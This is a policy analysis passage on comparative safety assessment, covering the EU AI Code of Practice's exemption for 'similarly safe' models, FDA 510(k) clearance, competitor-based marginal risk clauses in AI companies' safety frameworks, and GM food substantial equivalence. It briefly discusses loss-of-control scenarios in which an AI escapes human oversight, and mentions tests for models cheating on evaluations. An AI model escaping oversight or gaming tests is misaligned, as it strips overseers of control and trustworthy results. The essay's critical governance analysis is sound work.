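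The benchmark condition allows a "negligible margin of error", and developers may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. Some tolerance is necessary because scores vary by chance. If a new model and the reference model each solve 60% of tasks on average, and their errors are independent, the new model has about a 4% chance of scoring no higher than the reference on every one of five 100-task benchmarks. But a single short benchmark can also miss a real increase in capability. A new model that solves 65% of tasks on average would score no higher than the reference on a 100-task benchmark about a quarter of the time.

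The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for such uncertainty. It gives no number for this margin or for a minor gain, so two developers with the same scores could reach different conclusions. Longer benchmarks would leave less room for disagreement. A much smaller model usually avoids the problem because it scores well below its reference model.

A lower capability score is reassuring when the danger is misuse, but less so when the danger is an accident, because a weaker model may make more mistakes. If a developer replaced the model in a control system with a cheaper one, the replacement could pass the comparison on every capability benchmark because it is worse at the job. The Code lists unreliable performance as a possible source of risk, so the developer would have to consider it under the condition on known differences.

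### The duties that fall away

Most of what the developer may skip is outside scrutiny.

| Duty | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Have independent external evaluators test the model | Not required for that risk |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
| Update the Model Report at least every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
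| Publish a summary of the Model Report where this is needed to assess or reduce risks | Not required |
| Identify risks, send a Model Report to the AI Office and report serious incidents | Still required |

The Model Report must explain how both the reference model and the new model meet their conditions. The AI Office can therefore check the comparison, but the public may never see it.

The Code is less clear about how much internal testing a developer may skip. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for a hypothetical developer by the evaluation group METR, allows "lighter-touch evaluations" to confirm that a similarly safe model stays within known limits. METR warns that the example may not fully follow the Code. The Code's explicit exemption covers only external evaluations. It also lets developers avoid repeating earlier assessments, but only of the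 same model. However, Appendix 2 refers to "reductions" as well as exemptions, and the preamble calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk.

### Comparison with 510(k) clearance

Appendix 2 resembles the 510(k) test of substantial equivalence, but it limits the choice of baseline more tightly.

| | 510(k) clearance | Appendix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines accepted because they were already on sale | Devices sold before 28 May 1976 that don't need premarket approval | Models released before 10 July 2025 |
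| Later baselines | Most devices the FDA has cleared | Models that have completed the full assessment |
| Whose product can be the baseline | Any company's | In practice, usually the developer's own |
| Who decides | The FDA, before sale | The developer, which sends its reasons to the AI Office |
| What the comparison covers | Intended use, technology, safety and effectiveness | One systemic risk at a time, without benefits |
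| If the baseline later loses its status | Later devices keep their clearances | The developer has six months to find another reference model or do the skipped work |

Both systems accept old products that nobody had assessed under the new rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. Until then, a developer could compare a new model with one that doesn't yet meet the Act's requirements. But the developer can't use an old model if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, whereas a medical device with a poor safety record can remain a legal predicate.

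The old models should also matter less with time, because an AI model from early 2025 can serve as the baseline only for a new model that is hardly more capable, which excludes almost any new flagship. A device from 1976, by contrast, can have descendants that perform far better than it does. The exception could last longer for smaller AI models. Claude Opus 4 was on sale before the Code was published, and METR notes that Anthropic treated it as possibly able to help non-experts make biological weapons. It could still be a reference model if its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A new model with the same abilities but weaker safeguards would not qualify, because the comparison includes safeguards.

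The six-month deadline addresses the weakness in device law that the ProteGen sling's recall exposed, but six months is a long time if the reference model turns out to be dangerous. The deadline covers only the skipped work, and the developer's other duties still apply. A serious incident with the reference model can require the developer to update the dependent model's report within a "reasonable" time. If the dependent model's own risks are unacceptable, the developer must restrict it, add safeguards or withdraw it. Appendix 2 doesn't say who decides that a reference model has lost its status, so the rule depends heavily on the developer's willingness to recognise the problem.

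### Whether chains can form

Suppose model A completes the full assessment and the developer accepts model B because it is similarly safe. If B could then be the reference model for C, and C for D, small increases in risk could accumulate, as they can in drug trials.

Appendix 2 is better read as excluding B as a reference model. To qualify, a model released after the Code's publication must have completed the full assessment, and the rule on the six-month deadline describes the work skipped for a similarly safe model as "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment. B has not completed those parts. Its developer could complete them to make B a valid baseline, or compare C with A instead.

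A developer could argue that B did complete the assessment, because the Code never required the skipped parts for a similarly safe model. Appendix 2 does not expressly rule this out. But under that argument, many successive models could avoid external evaluation by comparison with one early model. That is hard to reconcile with the Code's instruction to interpret its terms in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The AI Office could settle the question with brief guidance.

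The baseline can move even if chains can't form. Each new flagship may pose more risk than the last and still pass the full assessment, after which it can be the reference model for smaller ones. How much the risk can increase this way depends on the developer's own tiers, which it can revise. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, says that Anthropic removed insider threats from one of its security standards ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had changed its view of the risk. Campos suspects that another reason was that the original standard was too hard to meet in time.

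Even a full assessment doesn't guarantee an external evaluation. A developer that searches early and finds no qualified evaluators may proceed without them, as long as it takes the added uncertainty into account. The reference model and smaller versions of it could then all reach the market without an independent test.

### A new function that benchmarks don't measure

A developer could train a version of an accepted model on power-network records and connect it to circuit breakers so that it can re-switch a national grid every second. If the new version scored no higher than the reference model on any test of weapons knowledge, hacking, persuasion or autonomy, it would pass the benchmark condition, because no standard benchmark measures how safely a model switches a grid.

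The rule would have to address the new function through its condition on risk scenarios. The reference model could not destabilise a grid through its own rapid switching, so the developer should identify this as a materially different way for harm to occur. The Code helps somewhat, because its examples of risks include major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure, and its list of possible sources of risk includes the ability to control physical systems.

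As with the FDA's "different questions" of safety, much depends on how broadly the developer words the scenario. If the reference model's assessment already covered "an AI model contributes to a power failure", a developer could claim that rapid switching is an example of that. The Code asks for an "appropriate" number of scenarios in appropriate detail, which leaves the wording to the developer, who benefits from a broad description. The condition on known differences is a second check, since the developer can hardly overlook that it has connected the model to breakers.

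Neither condition works if the developer doesn't know about the function. During training, a model might acquire an unexpected skill that no benchmark measures. The Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and its explicit exemptions don't remove that duty. This is a good reason to reject METR's lighter evaluations if they would replace open-ended testing with a few benchmarks. Another company could also build the grid controller after the model's release. The original developer must consider reasonably foreseeable uses and update its Model Report if the model's use changes enough to undermine its justification.

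If the developer does recognise the new risk, the reference model no longer helps. The developer must carry out the full assessment for that risk and decide how much of it is acceptable, without a record of anyone performing the task.

### Smaller sibling models and the rule in practice

Campos explains the case for the rule using three Anthropic models of different sizes. If a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus, the largest, is safe, and gives the other two similar safeguards, it should have little safety work left to do on them. When the danger is that a model could give expert help with a weapon, a smaller model trained in much the same way is unlikely to provide important information that the largest one can't.

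The rule could save considerable time, since evaluators who don't have to test Haiku can spend longer on Opus. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so one team testing three sibling models one after another would need about 12 weeks instead of four. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that qualified evaluators are in limited supply, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that giving outsiders more access can strain a developer's staff.

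The same paper explains the possible drawbacks of an exemption. Well-designed external evaluations make it less likely that a dangerous ability goes unnoticed, and they give governments and customers more reason to trust the results. If the evaluators of Opus missed an ability that Haiku shares, no independent evaluator would have a second chance to find it. Smaller models are also usually cheaper and may attract more users. A model with ten times as many users and the same rate of serious misuse per user would cause ten times as much harm. Benchmark scores don't account for the number of users, but the Code lists it as a source of risk, so a developer should consider it before treating a smaller model as similarly safe.

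As of late 2026, no developer appears to have publicly invoked Appendix 2 by name. Companies could be using it without the public knowing, because they send their justifications to the AI Office and don't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe model. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026.

Google DeepMind has used very similar reasoning under its own safety policy. Its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on results for Gemini 3 Pro, a more capable model that had not reached any of the company's "critical capability levels" for severe risk. The company later accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash based on results for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had evaluated under that policy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports no meaningful new capabilities or material gains in the areas the policy covers. If a later version relied on results for 3.8 Flash, this would start a chain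 of comparisons. Comparing the later version directly with 3.7 Flash would avoid this.

Those areas don't match the Code's list exactly. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the policy covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and manipulation, but takes only an exploratory approach to misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The results may therefore be a weaker baseline for loss of control than for cyberattacks. A comparison limited to these areas could also miss a new function outside them, such as switching a power grid.

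Anthropic has published separate safety tests for its smaller models, which shows that such testing is practicable. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* covers dangerous weapons, autonomous behaviour and attempts to cheat on tests. Anthropic also evaluated Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. The published tests don't show whether Anthropic relied on Appendix 2, because a company can do all this and still use the exemption from external evaluation.

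## AI companies' comparisons with other models

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer usually compares a new model with one of its own. AI companies' voluntary safety policies, often called frontier safety frameworks, allow wider comparisons. Some of these frameworks let a company weaken its protections or go ahead with a risky model partly because a rival's model is already as dangerous. This reasoning depends on marginal risk, which is the risk with a new model minus the risk at a stated baseline.

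### With and without today's AI

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1.0% with 2023 technology, 1.8% with the AI models already available and 1.9% once a company releases its new model. These figures are invented. Against a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the existing models, the release adds 0.1 percentage points. Against a "pre-AI" baseline of 2023 technology, AI has raised the risk by 0.9 points in total, including the new release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use and recommends that they make it clear.

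A company may use both a fixed baseline and one that depends on its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. To judge whether a model crosses it, the company asks what a well-funded team could do without the model, for example in a world with only the best AI of 2023. This threshold does not change as other models improve, but how the company responds once a model has crossed it can depend partly on its competitors.

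Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of the frameworks and found that Google DeepMind had removed the dates from the baseline in its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old threshold was a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, over the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new one refers only to "historical rates". If progress sped up by 30% a year, its rate would more than double within three years, but each year would be only 1.3 times as fast as the one before. A company that used recent years as its baseline might therefore never find a substantial acceleration.

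### The case for marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If an attacker can already download a model that gives the same help, withholding a second model may prevent very little harm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, makes this argument for models that only reproduce abilities people can get cheaply elsewhere. The expert report on frontier AI policy that California's governor commissioned also recommends focusing on marginal risk.

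The comparison can help developers decide where to focus their effort. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below that level. They also say developers should test again after a material change in training data, design or the tools a model can use, and should account for what others could make the model do by retraining it.

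Other fields reason similarly. Williams and colleagues note that biosafety experts may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low when several already work with the same virus. Unlike most AI companies, those laboratories work under strict regulation.

A company deciding on one release can't control its rivals' models, so the post-AI baseline, which includes those models, suits that decision. A government could restrict all the models at once, so a comparison with that baseline leaves out most of what the government could change.

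### What the companies' frameworks allow

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave a justification.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency and after consulting the government. By 2025 the exception was broader, and Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

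OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a similar clause with more conditions. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, judges that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that a careless rival limits how much risk OpenAI's own safeguards can remove.

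The table shows the comparison each company's framework allows and the date of the framework's latest version, taken from Zhu's records up to September 2026. Where a company has revised its framework since Williams and colleagues' review, the last column shows which version is described.

| Company | Latest framework | Comparison with other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Can justify going ahead partly by marginal risk, with extra disclosure and approval |
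| OpenAI | April 2025 | Can lower safeguards in response to a less careful rival, but must stay more protective than it |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | September 2025 version: can lower security for a model no more capable than public ones with weaker security |
| Meta | April 2026 | February 2025 version: a risk is critical only if the threat could not occur without Meta's model |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | February 2025 version: measures added ability over existing tools, including open-weight models |
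| Amazon | February 2025 | Measures added help over public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

Williams and colleagues found no comparison with competitors in the frameworks that xAI, Naver, Cohere, G42, Magic, Nvidia and Shanghai AI Lab had published by October 2025. xAI and Naver have since published new versions. What counts as a comparison isn't always obvious. Williams and colleagues date Google DeepMind's first one to February 2025, when the company wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them. Zhu dates the first such provision to September 2025.

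Anthropic made the largest change. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 it replaced that absolute commitment with two lists, one of measures it will take whatever others do and one of stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still listed the July revision of this policy as current on 2 December.

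The company says the change responds to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote in July that this situation had not yet arisen.

The new policy makes the comparison more visible than the old clause did. If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high but proceeds partly because its own share, the marginal risk, is small, it must explain how its models and protections compare with competitors'. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve the risk report, but when marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that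 helps oversee the company, must approve it too. These are sensible checks on how the company decides, but they don't limit the total risk it may accept.

Some of Anthropic's comparisons raise standards. If all competitors with similarly advanced models can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay its own models until it matches or exceeds their protections. If it has clear evidence of a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that its own models are safe. It will also try to match a competitor's better safety measure if it can do so at similar cost.

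### How much a company knows about a rival

To use any of these clauses, a company has to judge how capable a rival's model is and how well protected it is. Overestimating the rival's abilities or underestimating its safeguards would make the company's own weaker protections look harmless when they aren't. Williams and colleagues point out that competitive pressure could encourage both mistakes. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and their public test results may be incomplete or use different methods.

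Companies struggle to make this judgement even about their own models, and they have far less information about competitors' models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on extensive non-public data from Anthropic. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on its expectations of future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model probably hadn't met the threshold, and called that assessment uncertain.

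Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It did not wait for its rivals, and its policy allows such a pause whatever competitors are doing.

### Whether matching a riskier model adds risk

Suppose a company knows that a rival's model is equally capable and less protected. How much risk the company would add by lowering its own safeguards depends on how the harm would happen.

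The argument is most convincing for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it, so a second such model adds no risk if everyone who would misuse it already knows about the first and can easily use that instead. Williams and colleagues doubt both conditions, because some people would try only the best-known model, and running a large open-weight model takes more skill and equipment than using a chatbot.

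They also think two models would probably be more useful together than apart. Suppose an attack has two steps. One model succeeds at the first step 90% of the time and at the second 20% of the time, while the other model's rates are reversed. Either model alone completes the attack 18% of the time. Someone using each model for its stronger step completes it 81% of the time, even though the two models look equally dangerous in separate tests.

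For accidents, the number of people exposed matters more than whether a riskier product exists. In a hypothetical case, a company has 100 million users and causes 0.2 serious harms per million users a year, for example through bad medical advice. A less careful rival has 10 million users and causes one serious harm per million. Together they cause 30 harms a year. If the first company lowered its safeguards to the rival's level, the total would rise to 110. Its best argument for doing so is that strict safeguards may drive users to the rival, but even if half of its users switched for that reason, the total would be only 70.

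The argument is weakest for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. In general, a model with probability p adds (1 − b) × p to a baseline probability b. When b is 1%, the second model adds 0.99 percentage points, almost its entire risk, so the rival's carelessness hardly excuses it. When b is 90%, the same model adds only 0.1 points. The formula therefore makes a dangerous model look most acceptable when the existing risk is highest. It also leaves out interactions between escaped models. Williams and colleagues fear that these models could make each other's behaviour worse.

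The hypothetical AI that re-switches a national grid every second would mainly pose a risk of accidents. If one country had already installed it, a second country that did the same would face no smaller a risk of nationwide collapse. The second country could still learn from the first how the task goes wrong. A rival's system can therefore provide useful evidence without being an acceptable baseline.

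### Small increases across many companies

In the cyberattack example, the risk is 1.8% with existing models. Suppose five companies each release three models a year, and each company accepts any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points. If every release adds 0.08 points, all of them pass, but the yearly risk rises to 3.0% after one year and 4.2% after two, with each company contributing less than half a point.

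The arithmetic is the same as for drift in a series of drug trials, except that the total grows with the number of companies as well as the number of generations. Williams and colleagues compare the gradual increase to slowly heating water that a frog doesn't notice. Concordia AI and Z.AI also warn that small increases can compound across releases, and they want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Some releases could lower the risk, for example by helping defenders find security flaws first. But a rule based only on the latest increase would not show whether these reductions were keeping pace with the increases.

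An absolute limit of 2.5% would stop the ninth release, which would take the risk to 2.52%. A company could get the same result with a pre-AI baseline, because a comparative criterion becomes an absolute one once the baseline's date is fixed. For example, if the risk with 2023 technology was 1.0%, a rule allowing at most 1.5 points more would set a limit of 2.5%.

Either version needs someone to choose the number, which the companies have largely avoided doing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The researchers also warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the industry weaken its standards over time.

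A limit on total risk could be unfair to the company behind the ninth release, which could reasonably object to being the only one to stop when its model is no more dangerous than the first eight. The solution might be for every company to strengthen its safeguards, but no single company can arrange that. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

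Courts have faced a similar problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed at five mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. If courts accepted that defence, nobody would be liable, so in some jurisdictions they hold every owner responsible. Courts may apply the same reasoning to an AI company that lowers its safeguards because others have done so, especially if the company had already recognised the risk and protected against it.

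Companies can also loosen their frameworks. Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments in seven companies' frameworks and classed 75% of them as weakening a commitment, removing it or moving it elsewhere. That share leaves out 173 commitments that the companies added, and language models did much of the classification, with no second person checking it independently. The companies' own accounts of their revisions were less likely to make weakened commitments clear than strengthened ones. A competitor or regulator who reads only the latest version may mistake a lowered standard for the original.

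### A sudden fall after one careless release

Standards can also collapse in a few large steps. Suppose five companies each receive 1,000 dangerous requests a month and block 95% of them, so 250 get through in total. One company then weakens its safeguards and blocks only 50%, which raises the total to 700. If the other four respond by blocking only 55%, the total reaches 2,300. The four companies that followed account for 1,600 of the 2,050 additional requests that get through.

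All four could satisfy OpenAI's condition of staying more protective than the careless company while lowering their safeguards almost to its level. OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, would do more to prevent this, but its effect depends on what people do when a company blocks them. If everyone with a dangerous request moved to the careless company straight away, 2,500 requests would get through whether or not the other four lowered their safeguards. A company that wants to use the clause should therefore have evidence of how many people would switch.

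A limit on the combined risk from all companies would prevent a slow accumulation of risk even if every company behaved responsibly. To prevent a sudden fall in safety standards, governments could set minimum safeguards for every developer. Without such a minimum, the first company to use AI for an unprecedented task would set the baseline for the second, however little it had tested its system.

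### Replacing a process when nobody knows the right answers

Marginal risk is also useful when an organisation wants to replace part of an existing process with AI. Chen and colleagues' MARIA method assesses marginal risk without known right answers by comparing how predictable the old and new arrangements are, how capable each is and which one prevails when the two interact.

Suppose an organisation runs its old and new arrangements on the same 1,000 applications, and they reach the same decision on 960. In each of those 960 cases, both are right or both are wrong, so their overall error rates can differ by at most four percentage points, even if nobody knows which decisions were correct. Experts can then concentrate on the other 40. If they judge that the new arrangement was right in 25 and the old one in 15, the new one made ten fewer mistakes across the 1,000 applications.

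Evaluators can also test stability by submitting an application twice and changing only something irrelevant, such as the order of the documents. If the old arrangement changes its decision 8% of the time and the new one 3% of the time, the new one is more stable. Stability alone doesn't make it better, because a program that rejected every application would also be perfectly stable.

None of this shows whether the old process was good, since both arrangements might be wrong on 300 of the 960 applications where they agree. The organisation learns only that the change makes things no worse, which is enough if the old process was acceptable.

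The method also needs an existing process that makes the same decisions. For the grid-switching AI, evaluators could let the software recommend actions without carrying them out and compare its recommendations with what the operators did. But if the operators switch something ten times a day, they provide ten actions to compare with the AI's 86,400. The rest of the time, they leave the network alone. The AI would disagree with that almost every second, so the disagreement rate would put no useful limit on how much more dangerous the AI might be.

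## Genetically modified food with no counterpart

Comparing a new system with an existing process is uninformative when the new system does something the old process never did. Food regulators have faced a version of this problem since the early 1990s, when genetic modification began producing foods nobody had eaten before. They start with a test called substantial equivalence, a term borrowed from the FDA's rules for medical devices. European rules also state when assessors must stop relying on comparison and examine a food on its own.

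### Why regulators compare foods

Toxicologists usually test a chemical such as a pesticide by feeding animals doses thousands of times higher than people would eat. They look for a dose that does no harm, then set the limit for people well below it. Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards body, explains in its *Guideline for the Conduct of Food Safety Assessment* (2003) why this rarely works for whole foods. If tomatoes make up a tenth of a person's diet, a rat that eats nothing but tomatoes gets only ten times that share. The rat would also be malnourished, so any illness might come from the unbalanced diet.

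Many everyday foods contain substances that would probably look harmful in strict chemical safety tests, and scientists have fully assessed the risks of very few foods. Cassava root, for example, is toxic unless properly processed.

As a practical alternative, experts at the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, advised comparing a new food with a conventional one that has a history of safe use (*Safety Evaluation of Foods Derived by Modern Biotechnology*, 1993). Regulators can treat the two the same way for safety purposes if they are substantially equivalent, and should otherwise concentrate on the differences. One example is a potato with an added gene for a protein from a virus's outer coat. People have long eaten this protein in infected potatoes without known harm, so the modified potato counts as equivalent if it contains a similar amount and its natural toxicants and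 main nutrients haven't changed.

A case study in the same report shows the limits of this idea. Cheesemakers traditionally curdle milk with chymosin, an enzyme from calves' stomachs. A genetically modified (GM) bacterium can make the same enzyme, but with completely different impurities. The FDA found the two enzymes identical in structure and function, so comparison was enough for the enzyme itself. The bacterium and the manufacturing process needed direct evidence, so the FDA assessed them separately. Laboratories had used that strain for 30 years with no reported illness, and purification destroyed the bacteria.

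The OECD's experts offered little guidance on foods with no traditional counterpart. They wrote that further work would help establish what information and methods regulators needed.

### The 1999 critique

Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer criticized the concept in the journal *Nature* in October 1999. They objected that nobody had defined how similar two foods must be, and that regulators were substituting chemical comparison for biological tests. According to edie's *gm update food safety tests misguided say scientists*, they argued that scientists could not reliably predict a GM food's toxic effects from its chemical composition. They pointed out that nobody understood how grapes' genetics determined their flavour, even after centuries of winemaking.

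The OECD's own report supports the first objection. In its chymosin case study, an FDA scientist acknowledges that no agreed criteria existed for equivalence between enzyme preparations. A regulator could treat all enzymes used in food processing as equivalent, or only those that did the same job and came from the same species of microbe. Whether a preparation counted as equivalent therefore depended on how broadly the regulator drew the category, much as a device's clearance can depend on how broadly a reviewer words a safety question.

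Reuters (1999) reported that other scientists reacted angrily, and Porter's *Need for Testing of Bioengineered Foods Debated* describes defenders who called the criticism short-sighted and ill-informed. The plant scientists Anthony Trewavas and Christopher Leaver replied that the same argument would apply to every new conventionally bred crop variety. Testing each one under every combination of pesticide, disease and weather would be impossible. They were right to ask for consistency, and the OECD's experts knew of few cases in which breeding had accidentally made a crop more toxic. But their argument doesn't show that composition predicts toxicity.

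Defenders also replied that regulators had never relied on equivalence alone. For a soya bean with a bacterial gene that makes it tolerate a weedkiller, the evidence included a toxicity study of the new protein in mice and tests of whether the protein breaks down during digestion. This evidence is a good answer to the claim that regulators ignored biology, but a less complete answer to concerns about unintended changes elsewhere in the plant, because a test of one known protein can't detect them.

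A 2013 EU regulation requires a biological test of whole food from plants with a single modification. Companies must feed the food to rodents for 90 days. This test can miss a harm, just as a chemical comparison can. Mullins, Bresson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of existing guidelines for their adequacy*, considered a hypothetical wheat with less gluten and concluded that rats are not sensitive to the gluten-related effects that matter for people.

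### Comparison as a starting point

In its 2003 guideline, Codex Alimentarius describes substantial equivalence as "not a safety assessment in itself" but the starting point for one. A finding of equivalence could settle the question of safety under the OECD's approach, whereas Codex uses the comparison to identify what assessors need to examine. They look at the source of any added gene, where it went in the plant's DNA, the new substances it produces, and changes in nutrients, toxicants and allergens. They also consider how cooking or processing affects the food.

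The criterion is still comparative, because assessors ultimately decide whether the new food is as safe as its conventional counterpart. But they decide after examining the differences, so they don't have to define in advance how much difference equivalence allows. This largely answers the complaint about a missing definition, though the complaint about composition remains because assessors can examine only the differences they find.

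Codex Alimentarius states in a footnote to the accompanying principles that GM foods will not serve as conventional counterparts "for the foreseeable future". A GM maize that people have eaten safely for years therefore can't become the baseline for the next one. This prevents baseline drift through chains like the one that included the ProteGen sling, but regulators also lose a potentially useful comparison.

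The Codex guideline covers only foods that have a conventional counterpart. For the others, the European rules go further.

### Choosing a comparator in Europe

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses GM foods for the EU, adopted guidance on choosing comparators on 14 April 2011, together with updated guidance on assessing the food itself. An appropriate comparator must be genetically similar to the GM plant and have a history of safe use. Genetic similarity lets assessors attribute a difference between the two to the modification, and the history of safe use gives them reason to trust whatever hasn't changed.

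In practice, the history gets less attention. *Comparative safety assessment of genetically modified crops* (2023) examined EFSA's opinions from 2017 to 2021 and found that they describe how closely the comparator resembles the GM plant but give no specific information about the comparator's commercial use. The researchers had to look for this in other sources, such as US plant patents. Most of the comparators' genetic backgrounds did have a record of use or registration.

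Assessors also compare the GM plant with non-GM reference varieties, which show how much the crop naturally varies. In an invented example, a GM maize contains 12 grams of a nutrient per kilogram, its comparator contains 10, and the reference varieties range from 8 to 15. The maize differs from its comparator but stays within the range that people already eat. At 18 grams it would fall outside that range, and assessors would have to decide whether the difference mattered.

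Davies (2011), in *Comparator Selection for Stacked Events*, reports that some commenters on EFSA's draft wanted GM varieties to count as references too. EFSA did not consider this "for the time being". If it had, each accepted GM crop could have widened the range for later ones.

### Plants with several modifications

Breeders can cross GM plants to combine their modifications in a "stack". EFSA's draft rules required a conventional counterpart for a plant with one modification and preferred one for a stack. Once assessors had compared the single modifications with conventional plants, a company could compare the stack with a smaller stack that EFSA had already assessed. It could also use a "negative segregant", a relative from the same breeding programme that didn't inherit the modifications. Davies notes that commenters questioned using a negative segregant as the only comparator.

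Comparison with smaller stacks could produce a chain in which nobody compared the last plant with a conventional crop.

Bayer and Monsanto's application for an oilseed rape with three modifications shows how much the choice of comparator matters. According to *Scientific Opinion on an application by Bayer CropScience and Monsanto*, the companies submitted field trials from four seasons in Canada, with different comparators each season.

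| Season and number of sites | Comparator | Reference varieties |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, five sites | GM parent with two of the three modifications | GM parental lines |
| 2009, three sites | Two negative segregants | None |
| 2010, four sites | Conventional counterpart | Three GM varieties |
| 2011, eight sites | Conventional counterpart | Six non-GM varieties |

The 2008 trials could show the effect of adding the third modification but not the combined effect of all three. The 2009 trials gave no natural range. In 2010 the companies measured only composition, and their reference varieties were GM. EFSA's panel focused on the 2011 trials because they met all the requirements of its guidance. The companies had a conventional counterpart, so the panel didn't need to rely on a chain of GM plants.

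### A tomato with no suitable comparator

If no comparator exists, EFSA's guidance requires a comprehensive safety and nutritional assessment of the plant and the food made from it. *Safety assessment of genetically modified plants with deliberately altered composition* quotes two examples from the guidance: a food that isn't closely related to any food with a history of safe use, and a plant whose composition the developer intends to change significantly.

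Mullins and colleagues tested the rule on a hypothetical tomato. Its developer starts with *Solanum pimpinellifolium*, a disease-resistant, stress-tolerant wild relative of the cultivated tomato. The developer then edits several genes at once to give the plant large fruit that ripen together, a compact shape and plenty of vitamin C. This reverses the usual process, in which a developer adds a new trait to a familiar crop.

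No single plant is both genetically close to the edited plant and backed by a solid history of safe use. People eat its closest relative, the wild parent, only occasionally, and ordinary tomatoes, which do have that history, are genetically too distant.

The researchers describe two ways to proceed. One is a stand-alone assessment, in which experts examine the genetic changes, the substances in the fruit and, if necessary, the whole food, much as they would for other novel foods. They can judge whether the tomato suits its intended use, but they can't conclude that it is as safe and nutritious as a conventional crop. The EU might therefore have to authorise it for a narrower range of uses.

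The alternative is to use several comparators. The wild parent shows what the editing changed, and ordinary tomatoes show what the result means for people who eat it. In an invented example, the wild fruit contains 30 units of tomatine, a natural toxicant in tomatoes, the edited fruit 20 and an ordinary ripe tomato 5. The edited tomato has a third less tomatine than its parent but four times as much as the tomatoes it would replace. Mullins and colleagues prefer to keep elements of comparison where possible, and they recommend revising the guidance to support both methods.

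A new function doesn't always rule out comparison. The same researchers considered a maize that makes vitamin B12, which no ordinary plant does. Conventional maize was still a good comparator, because assessors could add the vitamin to the list of substances they measured and compare everything else as usual. They already knew about vitamin B12 from meat and dairy products and had found no harm from high intakes. The bacterial enzymes that the plant needed to make the vitamin were harder to assess because they had no history in food. The developer would have to test each one in animals for 28 days and consider whether they interacted.

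### How far the full assessment has developed

*New developments in biotechnology applied to animals* (2025) found that EFSA's guidance on GM animals calls for a comprehensive assessment when there is no comparator but lacks sufficient recommendations for carrying it out.

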